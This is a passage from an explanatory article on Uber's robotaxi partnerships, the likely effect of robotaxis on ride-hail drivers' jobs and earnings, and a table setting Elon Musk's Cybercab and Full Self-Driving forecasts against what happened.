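Uber is trying to solve this by offering other companies' robotaxis. Its app already offers Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. Uber has also promised more than $10 billion for robotaxi partnerships, including an agreement to buy 35,000 autonomous vehicles from the carmaker Lucid. Those cars will use software from the self-driving company Nuro. According to *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026), Uber planned to launch them in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2026 and in Houston by mid-2027.

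These partnerships make Uber less dependent on any one supplier, but they also change its business. Uber's human drivers supply their own cars, so an idle car costs the company little. If Uber buys 35,000 vehicles, it will have to keep them busy. Waymo is an awkward partner because it supplies cars to Uber in some cities and competes with it through its own app in others.

Uber could benefit from a contest that neither Tesla nor Waymo wins outright. Smaller robotaxi companies need passengers, and Uber already has them. Uber would be worse off if one company became large enough to offer short waits everywhere under its own name.

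Human drivers may have more to lose than Uber, which can take a fee whether or not a ride has a driver. Goldman's forecast of up to $440 billion in economic disruption includes drivers' lost wages, lower booking fees and lost car sales.

Waymo gives 51,000 rides a day in California. If a full-time driver gives 20 rides a day, that is the work of about 2,500 drivers. The number of jobs it has displaced is probably lower, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home. To measure the effect on drivers, researchers would need their trip counts and hourly earnings before and after robotaxis arrived, and the same figures from similar cities without robotaxis. Otherwise they might blame Waymo for losses caused by a change in Uber's pay rates or a slow tourist season.

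Drivers could also earn less even before they lose many trips, if robotaxis lower the fares that passengers will accept.

### Musk's record of forecasts

Much of the argument that the Cybercab could displace Waymo depends on Tesla's stated plans. Musk has a poor record of predicting when software will be ready, but Tesla has met several recent targets for the Cybercab.

| Forecast | What happened |
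|---|---|
| Customers' cars will drive unsupervised by the end of the following year, which Dow says Musk has promised every year for a decade | Not yet; Tesla now says mid-2027 |
| Europe and China will approve FSD in February 2026 (Musk, January 2026) | In December Musk was still hoping for EU-wide and Chinese approval that month |
| The Cybercab will cost less than $30,000 | Tesla priced it at $29,990, with a mandatory subscription |
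| The Cybercab will start in Dallas in November (Ashok Elluswamy, October 2026) | It did |
| Customers will receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026 | Not by 3 December; Musk promised "a few" that month |

The Cybercab also entered the Austin fleet on schedule, according to *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (Jewiss, 2026). Tesla's forecasts are usually more accurate when it only has to put existing cars into another city within a few weeks than when they depend on unfinished software or a regulator's decision.

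Musk has a financial reason to be optimistic in public. The pay package that shareholders approved in November 2025 could be worth $1 trillion to him, and one of its targets is a million robotaxis in operation, more than 700 times the number Robotaxi Tracker counted in December. Musk has said Tesla plans to have two million Cybercabs in the United States eventually. Kothari advises scepticism because Tesla has often promised large numbers and failed to deliver them.

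The production rate is another reason for caution. At 125,000 cars a year, the Texas factory would take 16 years to build two million, and some of the first cars would wear out before it finished. The Berlin factory could shorten that considerably, but it won't start building Cybercabs until 2029. The planned Miami launch on 10 December is much more plausible.
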